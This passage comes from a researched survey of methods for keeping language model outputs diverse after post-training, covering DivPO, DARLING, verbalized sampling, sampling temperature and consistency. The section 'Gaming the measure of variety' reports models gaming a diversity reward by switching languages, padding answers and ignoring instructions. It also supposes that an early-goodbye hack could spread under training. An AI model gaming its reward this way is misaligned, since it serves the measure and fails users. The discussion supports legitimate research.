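| Plain fried egg | 0.2 | 20% | Bad |
| Boiled lettuce | 0.0 | 1% | Bad |

The usual method would train the model to choose the omelette over the lettuce, which makes the most common answer even more common. DivPO trains it to choose the salmon over the fried egg. The preferred answer has a slightly lower reward in exchange for variety, and a larger ρ allows a bigger drop in reward. Lanchantin and colleagues also tried measuring rarity by word frequency, or by asking another language model which answers were most and least diverse.

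The simplest test in "Diverse Preference Optimization" (DivPO) asked models to invent a person with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation. Each model was sampled 10,000 times, and diversity was measured as the number of distinct values divided by the number of correctly formatted outputs. GPT-4o gave only 38 different occupations. Before it was trained for the experiment, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct named more than a tenth of its people Astrid. When training continually used new answers from the model as it changed, the average share of distinct values was 8.5% after DPO and 54.1% after DivPO. Nearly all outputs from both had the right format.

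This test suited DivPO because every correctly formatted answer earned the same reward, so the method could directly contrast the rarest valid answer with the most common one. The best version also selected answers by how rare their names, cities or occupations were, which is close to what the test measured.

DivPO increased word variety less in full stories than in word lists. When models listed five words for a story with a given title, DivPO with ρ at 30% used 74.6% more distinct words than DPO, and its reward score was 6.4% lower. Lanchantin and colleagues then had the original Llama model turn each list into a one-paragraph story. The stories from DivPO's lists contained only 15% more distinct words than those from DPO's lists. Counting words also doesn't show whether the plots differed.

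*Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing* (Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025) changes how much each example counts in DPO. The researchers measured each story's "deviation", meaning how much it differs in content or style from other stories for the same prompt, and used it as a weight in the training loss. A story with a deviation of 0.8 counts four times as much as one with a deviation of 0.2. They report that their model's stories were about as diverse in meaning as human-written ones from a Reddit forum, and that their quality, as measured by a reward score, was comparable to that of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1.

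### Borrowing variety from the base model

Choosing among an assistant's own answers can't help much if they are all egg dishes. Samuel, Chang and Iyyer (2026), in *Recovering Diversity Without Losing Alignment*, therefore also sampled answers from the base model. Their method, REDIPO, has four steps:

1. Sample answers from both the base model and the finished assistant.
2. Have the assistant rewrite the base model's answers.
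3. Remove answers that are unsafe or don't follow the instructions.
4. Build DPO pairs that favour answers adding something new, choosing among candidates that follow the instructions about equally well.

REDIPO was tested on NoveltyBench, a set of prompts with many acceptable answers. A classifier groups answers with the same meaning, and the score is the number of groups. REDIPO raised this score by 134% for a Qwen3 model, 33% for Olmo 3 and 44% for Llama 3.1. DivPO changed it by 0%, −6% and −4% on the same models. The REDIPO models largely kept their scores on standard tests of chat quality and instruction following, and they complied less often than before with a set of direct harmful requests.

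When Samuel and colleagues removed parts of the method, they found that the rewritten base answers and the preference for novelty drove the gain in variety. Much of the variety that post-training removes therefore seems recoverable from the base model, at least for open-ended questions. DivPO's poor result makes its success with invented people weaker evidence about chat, although Samuel and colleagues had an interest in showing their own method worked better.

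### Scoring each answer against the others

Reinforcement learning can put the comparison between answers directly into the reward. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, do this with a method called DARLING. The model writes eight answers to each prompt, and a classifier trained on human labels decides which of them are equivalent in meaning. Each answer's difference score is the share of the other answers that aren't equivalent to it. The reward is

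quality × difference

Suppose two of four answers to the dinner question suggest an omelette, one suggests salmon and one suggests pizza. Each omelette answer differs from two of the three others, so its difference score is 2/3. With a quality of 1.0, its reward is 0.67. The salmon answer differs from all the others, so with a quality of 0.9 its reward is 0.9, which is higher than the reward for either omelette answer. Rating each answer separately would have favoured the omelettes.

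Li and colleagues trained two sizes of Llama on 10,000 prompts from WildChat, the collection of real ChatGPT conversations described earlier, using a reward model to score quality. They measured quality by how often GPT-4o preferred a model's answers to GPT-4-turbo's, adjusted for length, and variety by the number of distinct answers on NoveltyBench:

| Training | Win rate (8B) | Distinct answers (8B) | Win rate (70B) | Distinct answers (70B) |
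|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 31.9% | 5.28 | 44.6% | 2.95 |
| Quality reward only | 48.7% | 2.08 | 73.3% | 2.31 |
| DivPO | 43.5% | 4.34 | – | – |
| DARLING | 55.2% | 5.49 | 80.4% | 4.26 |

DARLING did better on both measures than training for quality alone. DivPO preserved most of the smaller model's variety but didn't increase it, much as Samuel and colleagues found. This comparison is less likely to be biased against DivPO because several of DivPO's developers also worked on DARLING.

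Part of DARLING's advantage in quality came from leaving out a step in the quality-only method. That step divides rewards by their spread within each group, which magnifies tiny differences between nearly equal answers. When Li and colleagues removed it from the quality-only method too, the smaller model's win rate rose to 52.6%, so the difference score accounts for less than half of the gain in quality. The number of distinct answers barely changed, at 2.28. DARLING's variety also depended on leaving out the division, since it produced only 3.35 distinct answers with the division restored.

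The test of variety was also close to the training reward, because DARLING's classifier was trained on the same human labels as NoveltyBench's. The quality judges were separate from the training reward, so the higher win rates are better evidence that the varied answers were useful. On hard maths and coding prompts, DARLING's smaller model scored 31.1% and the quality-only model scored 33.9%, a difference within the margin of error.

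DARLING also improved results on competition maths, where it used a separate classifier for solution strategies. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained with DARLING solved 26.9% of problems on a single attempt and 61.0% within 128 attempts, compared with 23.4% and 53.4% for quality-only training.

Which differences are useful depends on the request. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* replaced DARLING's classifier with GPT-4o, which judged differences according to the type of task. This generally increased useful variety further. But all the training methods tested also increased variety on prompts with one well-specified answer, where variety is unwanted.

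### Multiplying or adding quality and difference

If the quality and diversity scores are multiplied rather than added, the same increase in diversity raises the reward more for a good answer than for a bad one, instead of raising it equally for both.

Suppose a group contains three omelette recipes with a quality of 0.6 and one string of nonsense with a quality of 0.1. An answer's difference score is the fraction of the other three answers it differs from, which is 1/3 for each omelette and 1 for the nonsense. Adding quality and difference gives each omelette 0.93 and the nonsense 1.1, so training favours the nonsense. Multiplying them makes training favour the omelettes, which score 0.2 each against 0.1 for the nonsense. A developer who adds the two scores can avoid the problem by giving difference a smaller weight, but has to find a weight that works.

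Multiplying still requires the developer to choose a suitable quality scale, because the result depends on where the scale starts. Adding 1 to every score leaves a standard reward model's predictions unchanged, but it raises the qualities to 1.6 and 1.1, so the omelettes earn 0.53 each and the nonsense earns 1.1. If scores are negative, multiplying rewards repetition, since a third of −0.6 is −0.2, which is a higher score.

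If all the answers are equivalent, such as four omelette recipes, multiplying quality by diversity makes every reward zero, so the model can't learn which recipe is best. Adding the two still rewards the better recipe. Neither method can favour a dish the model didn't suggest, such as salmon.

In Li and colleagues' experiment, adding rescaled scores worked nearly as well as multiplying, giving the smaller Llama model a win rate of 53.2% and 5.23 distinct answers. They chose multiplication mainly because it avoids matching the two scales and tuning a weight.

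### Raising the reward of unlikely answers

Other methods start from the distribution that training aims at. GX-Chen and colleagues, whose theory explains why that target can be narrow, proposed a remedy called MARA. It increases the rewards of good but unlikely answers by enough to make them as probable as a good answer that the reference model already favours. Two answers a and b have the same probability under the KL-penalised target when

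r(a) + β log π_ref(a) = r(b) + β log π_ref(b)

Suppose omelettes and salmon both earn a reward of 1.0, β is 0.1, and the reference model suggests omelettes 15 times as often as salmon. MARA raises the salmon's reward to 1.0 + 0.1 × log 15, or about 1.27, which changes the target from a 15-to-1 split to an even one. If the salmon's original reward were 0.9, MARA would still raise it to about 1.27, because it treats all answers above the developer's threshold as equally worth giving.

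GX-Chen and colleagues report more variety without lower quality on language tasks, with and without checkable answers, and on molecule design. In chat, though, spreading probability evenly over good answers can still concentrate it on one idea. If a thousand good answers suggest omelettes and ten suggest salmon, an even spread gives omelettes 99% of the probability.

MARA also depends on the reward model's scores to identify good answers. If a flattering but useless answer scores above the threshold, MARA trains the chat model towards giving it as often as the useful ones, even if the reference model almost never gave it.

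### Dividing by frequency

In *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) attribute mode collapse to a rich-get-richer effect. In their analysis, training pushes each outcome by its probability times its advantage (its reward minus the average reward).

Suppose the cooking assistant suggests omelettes 60% of the time, salmon 30% and burnt toast 10%. The good dishes earn a reward of 1 and the toast earns 0, so the average reward is 0.9 and both good dishes have an advantage of 0.1. Multiplying that advantage by how often each dish is suggested gives an update of 0.06 for omelettes and 0.03 for salmon, so omelettes become more common relative to salmon even though both earn the same reward.

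Sinha and colleagues call this collapse inevitable, but under their formula it happens only when rewards differ. If the assistant suggested only omelettes and salmon, both advantages would be zero, so the formula would not make either dish more likely. Random imbalances in sampling could still cause drift, as in the route-finding experiment described earlier.

Their solution divides each reward by the outcome's share of the sampled group. In a group of 12 omelettes and four salmon, all earning 1, each omelette's reward becomes 1.33 and each salmon's becomes 4. Without other penalties, the shares should settle in proportion to the original rewards. If omelettes earn 1.0 and salmon earns 0.9, the split is about 53% omelettes and 47% salmon.

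The method worked well on reasoning puzzles with several valid answers. The table shows the share of valid answers that the trained models found:

| Puzzle | Ordinary training | Dividing by frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Inferring causes | 16.0% | 43.9% |
| Reconstructing 3D shapes | 31.6% | 90.0% |
| Finding logical rules | 9.5% | 60.7% |

In molecule design, the method found 7,371 distinct high-scoring molecules on one task, compared with 5,695 for the existing approach. With a stricter score threshold, it found 1,580 compared with 418.

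A simpler experiment shows how dividing by frequency differs from an entropy penalty. An agent could reach two equally rewarded destinations on a grid, one by 35 paths and the other by seven. After ordinary training with an entropy term, the agent went almost entirely to the destination with more paths. With dividing by frequency, it still went to both, although it used only a few paths to each. If destinations are like ideas and paths are like wordings, the second result is closer to the variety that a user wants.

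This method would be harder to apply in chat, because almost every long reply is a unique string. Each reply would then make up the same share of its group, so dividing by that share would change nothing. A developer would first need something like DARLING's classifier to group replies by idea.

A target proportional to reward also makes poor answers too likely when there are many of them. A thousand mediocre dishes scoring 0.1 each would together make up 98% of the suggestions, leaving 2% for the omelettes and salmon. Sinha and colleagues' combined objective includes a KL penalty, which should limit this if the reference model rarely suggests such dishes.

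### Matching a target within each group

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, propose DMPO, which gives every sampled answer a target share based on its reward. If two answers score 1.0 and 0.9 and the temperature is 1, their target shares are 52.5% and 47.5%. Training adds a penalty for the squared gap between these shares and the model's relative probabilities for the answers, adjusted for length.

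DMPO was tested on optimisation problems, such as finding a short route through several cities. The score compares each solution with one from a conventional solver and counts invalid solutions as zero. On text problems, DMPO scored 43.9%, compared with 40.1% for ordinary reinforcement learning. Average accuracy on maths rose from 42.5% to 44.5%.

These results concern quality more than variety. The model may have found better solutions because it kept exploring instead of settling on the first one that worked, but the researchers don't report how many different solutions it found. DMPO produced lower entropy than ordinary training, which they interpret as "structured diversity".

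DMPO also gives each sampled answer its own share, so if three of four sampled recipes are for omelettes and one is for salmon, the omelettes would get three shares and the salmon one. In chat, this could preserve several wordings without making the ideas more varied.

### Keeping the choice of topic separate

*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* presents annotation-anchored training, which adds short tags before each pretraining passage. The tags describe things such as the passage's topic, location and characters, and the model learns to write them and then text that fits them. The example answers in SFT also have tags, but the model isn't trained to predict them. It can therefore learn how to answer without narrowing its choice of what to write about.

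When a user asks for a story, the model first generates tags, such as a location in Baghdad, and then the story. The table shows story diversity as entropy over labels such as genre, location and main character, for models with 2.5 billion parameters:

| Model | Entropy |
|---|---|
| Base model | 8.56 |
| Standard SFT | 6.88 |
| Annotation-anchored SFT | 8.30 |

The method recovered about 85% of the diversity lost in standard SFT. Average accuracy on knowledge and reasoning tests was almost the same, at 62.3% compared with 62.4%. The stories were more diverse at a given level of quality, as judged by a language model.

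The method needed tags both in pretraining and at answer time. Without tags at answer time, entropy fell to 7.01. A 1-billion-parameter model with tags only in SFT had an entropy of 7.06, compared with 7.67 for the full method and 6.64 for standard SFT. Because the method needs tags in pretraining, a developer can't easily apply it to a finished chat model.

The researchers also trained models on sets of about 200,000 short stories, varying the number of topics from five to 48. Models trained with standard SFT wrote stories about as narrow as their training examples, while the number of topics affected the annotation-anchored models much less. This is direct evidence that narrow SFT data can cause narrow output without preference training.

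However, the experiments compared annotation-anchored training only with SFT. A later round of reinforcement learning could still narrow the choice of tags if some topics earned higher rewards, unless the developer protected the tags at that stage too. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) describes a related approach that gives the base model extra training on varied creative writing before reinforcement learning.

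### Which methods researchers have tested on chat

The strongest evidence for chat comes from DARLING and REDIPO:

| Method | Tests |
|---|---|
| DivPO | Invented people and stories; open-ended chat prompts in later comparisons |
| Diversified DPO | Creative writing |
| REDIPO | Open-ended chat prompts and standard chat tests |
| DARLING | Chat, creative writing and maths |
| MARA | Language tasks and molecules |
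| Dividing by frequency | Grids, reasoning puzzles and molecules |
| DMPO | Optimisation problems, maths and visual reasoning |
| Annotation-anchored training | Stories and open-ended chat prompts, with small models after SFT |

None of these experiments trained on thumbs or heart reactions from live users. DARLING used prompts from real users, but a reward model supplied the ratings.

### Gaming the measure of variety

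A diversity reward is also a proxy, so a model can learn to exploit it. This happened when Li and colleagues replaced DARLING's classifier with a count of four-word phrases that appeared in only one answer. On maths problems, the model often earned the reward by switching languages or adding irrelevant reflections. In one case, after giving the final answer, it described what it had learned, suggested similar problems and rated the difficulty. Single-attempt accuracy fell to 22.5%, below the 23.4% from training without a diversity reward.

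In chat, the damage from the phrase count was less obvious. The smaller Llama model's win rate was 53.8%, close to DARLING's, but it gave only 3.59 distinct answers on NoveltyBench, compared with DARLING's 5.49. A developer who measured only quality and wording could easily have missed this difference. Karouzos and colleagues found that Olmo 3's phrases stayed varied even as its meanings converged.

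A classifier that judges meaning is harder to exploit, but some of DARLING's answers suggest that a model can still do so. One prompt asked the model to name a single shop to try for a leather wallet and to give no explanation. The original 70-billion-parameter model suggested Amazon all four times. After DARLING training, it suggested Fossil once, Coach once and Bellroy twice, and each time added a long justification despite the instruction.

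Li and colleagues regard the two Bellroy answers as meaningfully different because the reasons differ, but to someone who wanted the name of a shop, they are the same answer. When asked for a random number, the trained model gave 53 twice in four attempts, with different explanations of how it had chosen. Adding explanations would raise the model's difference score if the classifier counted them as new information, but these examples don't prove that the model learned to do this.

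Padding can distort embedding distance in the same way. Suppose an embedding gives each sentence in a reply equal weight and treats unrelated sentences as completely different. If five replies suggest an omelette in the same sentence and then each add a different four-sentence family anecdote, any two of them share one sentence in five, so their similarity is 0.2 and their distance is 0.8. If the five replies instead suggest different dishes but share four stock sentences, their similarity is 0.8 and their distance is only 0.2. The measure therefore rates the repeated omelette as more varied than the five different dishes. Real embeddings are more complicated, but they also summarise a whole reply in one list of numbers.

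### Patterns that the measure misses

A model can also narrow its answers in ways that the diversity measure doesn't capture. For example, *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* found that emotional arcs and openings converged even after diversity-preserving training, and tentatively attributed this to hacked preference signals.

This could happen with DARLING's reward. Suppose eight stories have different heroes, settings and plots, so the classifier gives each a difference score of 1. The reward then equals quality alone. If the reward model scores hopeful endings 0.1 higher, training favours them as it would without a diversity requirement. The chat experiment used a KL weight of only 0.001, so even this small gap would shift the target strongly towards hopeful endings.

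This is reward hacking only if the reward model overrates hopeful endings. Researchers could check by having readers rate stories that differ only in their endings and comparing the ratings with the reward model's scores. Imitation may also contribute, as it may have in the fiction Li and colleagues studied in *Narrative Flattening*.

Adding emotional arcs to the diversity measure would probably help keep arcs varied, but the model's outputs could still converge in pacing, humour or moral, because each measure helps preserve only the kinds of variety it captures.

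A diversity reward could help a new hack to spread. Suppose 2.8% of a model's replies contain an early goodbye, as in Meta's most aggressive version, and the model writes eight replies to a prompt. If one of them says goodbye, there is an 82% chance that none of the others does. If the classifier treats those seven as equivalent, each has a difference score of 1/7 and the goodbye has a score of 1. DARLING would then multiply the goodbye's quality by a number seven times as large as theirs. DivPO would also prefer the goodbye for being rare if it scored well enough to count as good. Either method would start to discourage the goodbye only after it had become common.

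## Experiments with variety forced at answer time

Entropy penalties and diversity rewards change a model's weights, so only someone who can train the model can use them. Other methods leave the weights unchanged and instead change how the model picks each token, which phrases it may write, or how the request is worded. Users can apply some of these without the developer's help.

### Temperature

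A language model writes by drawing each token at random from its next-token probabilities. Temperature changes these probabilities before the draw. The formula, as *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) gives it, raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one:

new p(x) = p(x)^(1/T) / (sum of p^(1/T) over all tokens)

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and higher temperatures make them more even. Suppose the cooking assistant suggests an omelette 99% of the time and salmon 1%. A temperature of 2 takes the square roots of these probabilities, 0.995 and 0.1, which rescale to 91% and 9%. Salmon is now nine times as common, but most people still get an omelette. Even a temperature of 4 only brings the split to 76/24.

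A real model also gives a little probability to every other token it knows, and most of those make no sense in the sentence. Suppose 100,000 such tokens share 0.1% of the probability equally:

| Temperature | Omelette | Salmon | Nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.9% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 1.2 | 95.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.5 | 66% | 3% | 31% |
| 2 | 9% | 1% | 90% |

The probability of "salmon" never gets much above 3% at any temperature, because the nonsense tokens gain probability faster. This problem, which a large entropy penalty also has, recurs at every token of the answer.

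Measurements on real models show a similar pattern. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) found that at a temperature of about 1.9, an OLMo model's continuations were as varied as the human text it had learned from. But much of that variety was unlike the variety in human text. At that temperature, less of the generated text fell within the range of real continuations, and the text scored as less plausible under a separate language model.

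Raising the temperature doesn't always increase variety in meaning either. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) had models respond to one another repeatedly. Within a run, semantic diversity was generally highest at intermediate temperatures and lower at both extremes. The paper tentatively suggests that a conversation needs some coherence to move to a new subject. It also warns against concluding that higher temperatures generally reduce diversity.

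Where the randomness is added also matters. *Intent Factored Generation* (2025) had Qwen models write comments on news stories, sampling a short statement of intent before each comment. Sampling the intent at a higher temperature than the comment gave more coherent text at a given level of diversity, presumably because the randomness then mostly affects what the comment is about and less how it is worded.

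Changing the language in which a model reasons can also substitute for raising the sampling temperature. In *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026), a model that reasoned in a mixture of languages at temperature 1 gave answers about as varied as one that reasoned in English at temperature 2.

Some tasks gain little from forced variety. On a set of common-sense questions, *Auxiliary-Hyperparameter-Free Sampling* (2025) found that Qwen2.5-7B already scored above 93% for diversity at a temperature of 0.5. Higher temperatures barely raised that score but made the model much less accurate. But the score is based on repeated phrases, so answers could score high even if their reasoning varied little.

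### Why cutting off unlikely tokens doesn't solve it

Developers usually combine temperature with a cutoff that discards improbable tokens. In the omelette example, both dishes rank above all the nonsense tokens, so a cutoff that kept only the two dishes would remove the nonsense and restore the 91/9 split.

In *Sampling More, Getting Less*, Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how well 14 real models rank valid next tokens above invalid ones. The researchers took a partly written answer, tried possible next tokens one at a time, let the model finish each version with its most probable continuation, and had another model judge whether the result was valid. A few valid tokens held most of the probability, but the rest were scattered far down the ranking among invalid ones, so any cutoff either discarded valid tokens or admitted invalid ones.

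The trade-off got worse over the first three tokens, which was as far as they could feasibly test. The losses multiply over a whole answer. If a cutoff discards 10% of the valid continuations at each of 20 positions, only 12% of the valid answers remain possible. Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove a general version of this, which holds even for a cutoff that adapts perfectly to each position, if enough positions have the trade-off. Larger models did only slightly better.

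Their proof covers methods that keep the top of the ranking and discard the rest, but not methods that change the ranking, for instance by changing the prompt. They report that GPT-5.5 repeatedly answers "Valparaíso, Chile" when asked for a random city. Discarding the bottom of the ranking won't do much about that, but a user could ask for a list of fifty cities instead.

### Penalties on repeated words

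A repetition penalty lowers the score of any token that has already appeared in the text. Lowering a token's score by 1 divides its odds by about 2.7. If the assistant has written "delicious", the penalty makes "tasty" more likely next time.

The penalty applies to necessary repetition as well as tedious repetition. Suppose it subtracts 0.5 from a word's score for each earlier use, and a program has already used the variable name "total" ten times. The name's score drops by 5, which divides its odds by about 150. A model that would have written "total" 99% of the time writes it 40% of the time, and otherwise it may refer to a variable that doesn't exist. The penalty also makes the model less likely to repeat brackets and commas in code, or the word "eggs" in an omelette recipe, where they are needed.

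A more careful version called DRY ("Don't Repeat Yourself") penalises only sequences that have already appeared word for word. Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025) say in *Antislop* that it reliably prevents a model from getting stuck in a loop. It could therefore help with habits that build up within a conversation, if it also checks the earlier replies. But DRY can't detect a phrase that appears once in each of a thousand separate conversations, which is the usual form of output collapse.

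Another method, XTC ("Exclude Top Choices"), removes the most probable tokens when they exceed a threshold. This does act on the first use of a phrase, but Paech and colleagues point out that the most probable token isn't necessarily overused. For example, "pepper" is the most probable word after "salt and", and in a recipe it is usually the right one.

### Banning overused phrases

Paech and colleagues target overused phrases directly. They had each model write 2,000 pieces of fiction and compared the word and phrase frequencies with those in human writing. Gemma 3 12B used the name "Elara" about 85,000 times as often as people do, and wrote about hearts hammering against ribs roughly 1,200 times as often.

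The simplest way to ban a word is to forbid its first token, but many words may share that token. If a model splits "catatonic" into "cat" and "atonic", banning "catatonic" this way also bans every other word that starts with the token "cat". According to Paech and colleagues, asking the model to avoid certain words, as OpenAI did with goblins in Codex, has limited effect and can backfire.

Their Antislop sampler waits until the whole banned phrase has appeared. It then goes back to where the phrase began, lowers the probability of the first token and draws again. A strength setting s, from 0 to 1, controls the reduction:

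new probability = old probability × 10^(−10s)

At s = 0.2, a banned word's probability falls to a hundredth of its original value. If a user asks for an essay on tapestry weaving, the model might give "tapestry" a probability of 99% and "mural" 0.05%. The ban reduces "tapestry" to 0.99%, which is still about twenty times the probability of "mural", so the sampler's cutoff removes "mural" and keeps "tapestry". At s = 0.4, the sampler removed about 90% of banned phrases from ordinary stories but still allowed them when the prompt required them.

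At full strength, the sampler removed every banned phrase from Gemma's stories, even with a list of 8,000. GPT-5 rated these stories slightly above the originals, which scored about 68 out of 100. Banning the first token of each phrase instead, with the same list, reduced the score to 28 and filled the text with repetition and spelling errors. Human readers might disagree with GPT-5, and Paech and colleagues recommend repeating the test with people.

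The main drawback is that backtracking slows text generation, by 69% with 1,000 banned phrases and by 96% with 8,000. The researchers call these worst cases because few developers would need such long lists. They also offer a way to train the same bans into the model, which avoids the delay but changes the model's weights.

Banning a phrase doesn't prevent a model from expressing the same idea in other words. Paech and colleagues cite earlier work on machine translation in which models replaced banned words with slight misspellings or closely related words. Their sampler can also ban sentence patterns, and it removed every "not X, but Y" construction from a small Qwen model's text. But if a ban only changes Elara's name to Nadia and makes her heart pound instead of hammer, the story is still the same. The suppression rate would be 100% because it counts only listed phrases.

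### Asking for answers with probabilities

Zhang and colleagues, who proposed that preference training narrows answers because raters like familiar text, suggest changing the prompt. Their method, verbalized sampling, asks the model to sample five responses at random from the full range of possibilities and give each a numerical probability. Another version asks only for unusual responses, each with a probability below 0.10.

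Zhang and colleagues argue that a collapsed model gives the most typical response to whatever it is asked. When asked "Tell me a joke about coffee", it gives one particular joke, but when asked for several jokes with probabilities, it gives a varied set because it has learned that such sets are varied. In the omelette example, an assistant that almost always suggests omelettes might still list omelette 40%, salmon 25%, pizza 15%, curry 12% and soup 8%. A program could then pick one at random using those probabilities, and only 40% of users would get an omelette suggestion.

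They tested the method on models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and others. For the creative tasks, they collected 30 poems, stories or jokes per prompt, five at a time. The average embedding distance between answers was 1.6 to 2.1 times as high as when they asked for one answer at a time. Only 14% of all pairs come from the same list, so if the average covers all pairs, most of the gain must come from differences between separate requests rather than from the model avoiding repetition within a list.

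One prompt asked for a story starting "Without a goodbye,". When asked directly, the model wrote three stories in which a character named Elara vanishes, leaving one side of the bed cold. With verbalized sampling, it wrote about a friend's email announcing a move to Patagonia, the last star going out, and a DJ collapsing at his turntables.

The benefits extended beyond fiction:

- **Questions with many valid answers**, such as naming a US state. The models covered more of the valid answers, and nearly all their answers were still correct.
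- **Simulated conversations about donating to charity.** The amounts donated were closer to those of real people, although the simulated donors' language was more complex.
- **Maths problems for training other models.** Models trained on the problems averaged 36.1% on maths tests, compared with 30.6% when the problems came from direct requests and 32.8% with no extra training.

The gain in diversity was 1.5 to 2 times as large for GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as for their smaller versions. Quality fell somewhat under the standard prompt, and fell more in the smaller models. Two variants of the prompt improved quality in the larger models instead of lowering it. One asks the model to reason first, and the other asks for more answers over several turns. Quality also fell when the prompt asked for too many answers at once. The method also costs more, because a user who wants only one joke must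 pay to generate five.

### Whether the probabilities matter

Part of the gain comes simply from asking for several answers. Zhang and colleagues had people rate how different pairs of answers were, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| Task | One at a time | Plain list of five | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
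| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

A plain list achieved 93% of the improvement for jokes but almost none for stories, so asking for probabilities seems to have helped with stories.

Later studies support asking for a list more clearly than asking for probabilities. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) used the several-turn variant to write test cases for AI agents and found them more varied than test cases requested one at a time. The single requests had neither a list nor probabilities, so the comparison doesn't separate the effects of the two. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared prompts that asked for one answer, two answers or every valid answer at once, and found that asking for every valid answer gave the most diverse set.

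The probabilities that the model states may be unreliable. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) notes that Zhang and colleagues mainly evaluated diversity, and checked the stated probabilities only on closed sets of answers such as states and countries. It also cites research in which models gave a single answer and stated their confidence in it. That confidence was mostly between 80 and 100%, and usually a multiple of five. In the omelette example, the "40%" is text that the model wrote, and it needn't match how often the model would suggest omelettes or how many people want one. Writing the probabilities can still make the answers more varied.

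Liu and colleagues' results also show that a long list of answers can be more varied but lower in quality. They scored each set of 50 answers by the total quality of its distinct answers, as a share of the best possible total. On prompts from real ChatGPT users, the highest-scoring of 18 models overall was an OLMo 2 model with only 1 billion parameters. About 43 of its 50 answers were distinct, but their average quality was 3.0, against 3.7 when the researchers picked a model at random for each prompt. A program that chose a suitable model for each prompt raised the score from 23.8% to 26.3%, with fewer but better distinct answers. Choosing the best model for every prompt would have scored 33.0%.

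### Can prompting undo what training did?

Karouzos and colleagues traced the loss of variety through Olmo 3's training and conclude that it "cannot be addressed at inference time alone". Zhang and colleagues conclude that prompting can mitigate this loss. The two conclusions rest on different tests, so they do not necessarily contradict each other.

The only change Karouzos and colleagues made at answer time was to switch off the Think models' reasoning. They kept the sampling temperature at 0.6 and relied on *Improving Diversity in Language Models* for the claim that temperature can't recover the lost diversity. They didn't ask the models for lists or probabilities, so their evidence is too narrow for their conclusion. *PRISM* (2026) cites their study for a more cautious point, that training data and weights, as well as sampling choices, can shape the loss of diversity.

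Zhang and colleagues used poems to test verbalized sampling on a similar series of checkpoints from the 70-billion-parameter model Tulu 3. The base model's diversity was 45.4%. With direct requests, diversity fell to 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO, while with verbalized sampling it stayed at around 30% throughout. After DPO, the model kept about two-thirds of the base model's diversity with verbalized sampling, compared with 24% with direct requests.

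So most of the variety was still in the weights after training, but the model responded differently to an ordinary request. Removing the chat template had a similar effect in Yun and colleagues' experiments. Liu and colleagues' results also suggest that the variety remains. On their simplest questions, such as naming a country in North America, the best model listed 96.9% of the valid answers when asked for all of them.

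Karouzos and colleagues are right in a narrower sense, because the weights still produce the same narrow range of answers to a plain request. If a thousand people each ask for a poem in the usual way, verbalized sampling won't make their poems more varied unless the developer adds it behind the scenes. Prompting also failed to recover a third of the diversity on Tulu, although some of the base model's variety may have come from poems that ignored the request.

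*Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) gives some evidence that a model's weights limit how much variety prompting can recover. It put some of the original pretrained layers back into finished models, without any new training. On questions with many valid answers, these models gave more varied answers than the ordinary finished models, even when both used verbalized sampling, and remained highly accurate.

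Verbalized sampling would be easy to run on the Olmo 3 checkpoints, using the same 15 tasks and measuring diversity among correct answers separately. The Think models would be a hard case for the method, because smaller models gained less from it and Zhang and colleagues designed it to counter a bias in preference data, not the effects of narrow SFT examples.

Verbalized sampling also doesn't remove a reward hack. If training on hearts had taught the cooking assistant to end every reply with a cheerful goodbye, a list of five replies could include different dishes but still have a goodbye after each one.

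## The cost of variety in consistency

Making answers more varied can also make them less dependable. A cooking assistant can usefully suggest a different dish every evening, but it shouldn't give a different oven temperature each time for the same recipe. This problem is separate from a drop in quality, because two answers can each be good and still contradict each other.

Companies that build services on chat models lose predictability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) notes that an AI agent is harder to audit if it takes different steps each time, and harder to budget for if its costs fluctuate. *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) lists answers that should be the same for everyone, such as what a warranty covers, and warns that inconsistency can expose a company to lawsuits. In *Same Feedback, Different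 Answer* (2026), Claude Fable 5 looked for themes in the same customer feedback several times, and many themes from one run had no match in another.

### Telling useful variety from unreliability

One test is to imagine showing a user two of the answers together. Someone told to cook salmon wouldn't doubt that advice after learning that a neighbour was told to make an omelette. But if the assistant tells one person to bake a loaf at 230 °C and another to bake the same loaf at 130 °C, both have reason to doubt their instructions.

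Answers to the same question need to be consistent as well as individually reasonable. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025) repeatedly asked three models, all now outdated, which side should win in 500 legal disputes. One model's verdicts conflicted on 10.6% of the questions, another's on 43.0% and the third's on 50.4%. A legal expert reviewed pairs of conflicting answers and found none of the reasoning unsound. Still, a client who reads that she should win would want to know that the same model might have favoured her opponent, so an answer saying that the case is close would be more useful.

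The amount of variation in a model's answers doesn't show whether that variation is useful. *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) explains that a model may vary its answers because it doesn't know the right one or because the question has several right answers. *Semantic Energy* (2025) points out that a model can also look reliable because it gives the same wrong answer every time.

Consistency in a chat model can mean giving the same facts when asked again, giving the same advice to people in the same situation, keeping a stable persona through a conversation, or reliably refusing harmful requests. More random output affects these four to different degrees.

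### The same facts

*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test, asking each model every question five times. Each model gave the same answer all five times on 92 to 94% of the questions. When a model got a question wrong, it usually gave the same wrong answer every time.

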